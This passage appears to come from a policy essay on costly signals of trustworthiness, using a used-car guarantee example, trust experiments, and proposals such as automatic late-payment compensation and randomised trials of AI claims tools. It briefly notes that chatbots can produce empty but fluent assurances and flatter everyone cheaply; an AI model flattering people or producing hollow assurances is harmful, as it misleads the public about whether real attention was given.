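The label is useful because it is hard for a bad producer to get. The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta developed a general theory of such signs. Cook explains that they separate two problems of trust. The primary problem is whether a person will do what you rely on them to do. You can't see honesty directly, so you look for signs of it, such as a steady gaze or a professional certificate. Dishonest people have good reason to copy those signs, so the secondary problem is whether to trust the signs.

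The answer depends on what a sign costs. It separates honest people from dishonest ones if two conditions hold:

benefit of being trusted > cost of the signal, for the trustworthy

benefit of being trusted < cost of the signal, for the untrustworthy

Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, give the example of a used-car dealer who offers a three-year guarantee. To use invented numbers, a guarantee might let any dealer charge £600 more for a car. A dealer with good cars expects to spend £100 on repairs and gains £500. A dealer with bad cars expects to spend £1,500 and loses £900, so only the first dealer offers the guarantee. A glossy brochure that costs £20 a car doesn't help the buyer tell the two dealers apart, because both can afford it.

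Such signals don't always raise trust. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran experiments in Britain, Russia and Switzerland in which some people could pay to show that they had a long-term interest in cooperating. This did not increase trust overall and sometimes reduced it. They think this happened because many people without such an interest behaved decently anyway, so the doubt the signal was meant to remove was often unfounded. An expensive signal is most useful where people have good reason to be suspicious.

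AI weakens signals that are credible because they take effort to write. A detailed two-page reply to a complaint used to be fair evidence that an official had spent an hour on the case, but a chatbot can now write one in seconds whether or not anyone has looked into the complaint. The same applies to a thoughtful apology, a long summary of what the public said in a consultation, or a compliance statement. Personal attention is also a weaker signal, because an AI can flatter everyone with no extra effort. Jones and colleagues found that persuaders who flattered people in their first message were more likely to succeed, though they can't yet say that flattery was the cause.

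Advertising also loses some of its value as a signal. Przepiorka and Diekmann cite an older argument that a firm with poor products won't pay for expensive advertising, since disappointed customers won't return. The signal works only if advertising is expensive and customers can go elsewhere. AI makes advertising cheaper, and a passport office's customers can't switch to a competitor.

A signal of trustworthiness remains informative when sending it would hurt an institution that behaves badly. A benefits office can pay claimants automatically for every week a decision is late, let inspectors arrive without warning, or accept the rulings of an independent tribunal. All of these would hurt a slow or unfair office, however well its chatbot wrote. They are still weaker signals than the car dealer's guarantee because taxpayers cover the compensation, but the signal is stronger if the money comes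 out of the office's own budget.

Checking also matters more when imitation is easier. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models a contest between people who pretend to be something they are not and those who try to catch them. In the model, moderately accurate checks can keep pretence rare even when the stakes are very high, and the amount of pretence depends on how much the targets care about catching it, not on how much the pretenders want to succeed. The model isn't about public bodies, but it suggests that a government worried about fluent, empty assurances should spend more on inspectors.

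### Using AI to improve the service

An institution can also use AI in its work, which gives people better grounds for trust than any message. There is little measured evidence that this has made an institution more trustworthy. One of the better examples is the Department of Veterans Affairs' search of survey comments for signs of a crisis, because auditors could check the number of early interventions against case files. That number doesn't measure how many of these veterans the staff would have reached anyway, or how many benefited.

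A benefits agency could get stronger evidence by giving an AI tool for processing claims to half of its offices, chosen at random. After a year, it would compare the two groups' waiting times and the share of their decisions that tribunals overturned, and only then compare trust. Speed alone would be a poor measure, since a tool that wrongly refused difficult claims would also shorten waiting times. If trust rose mainly in the offices where decisions became both faster and more accurate, the agency would have good evidence that it had earned the increase. The agency should keep the tool if decisions improved, even if trust didn't rise.
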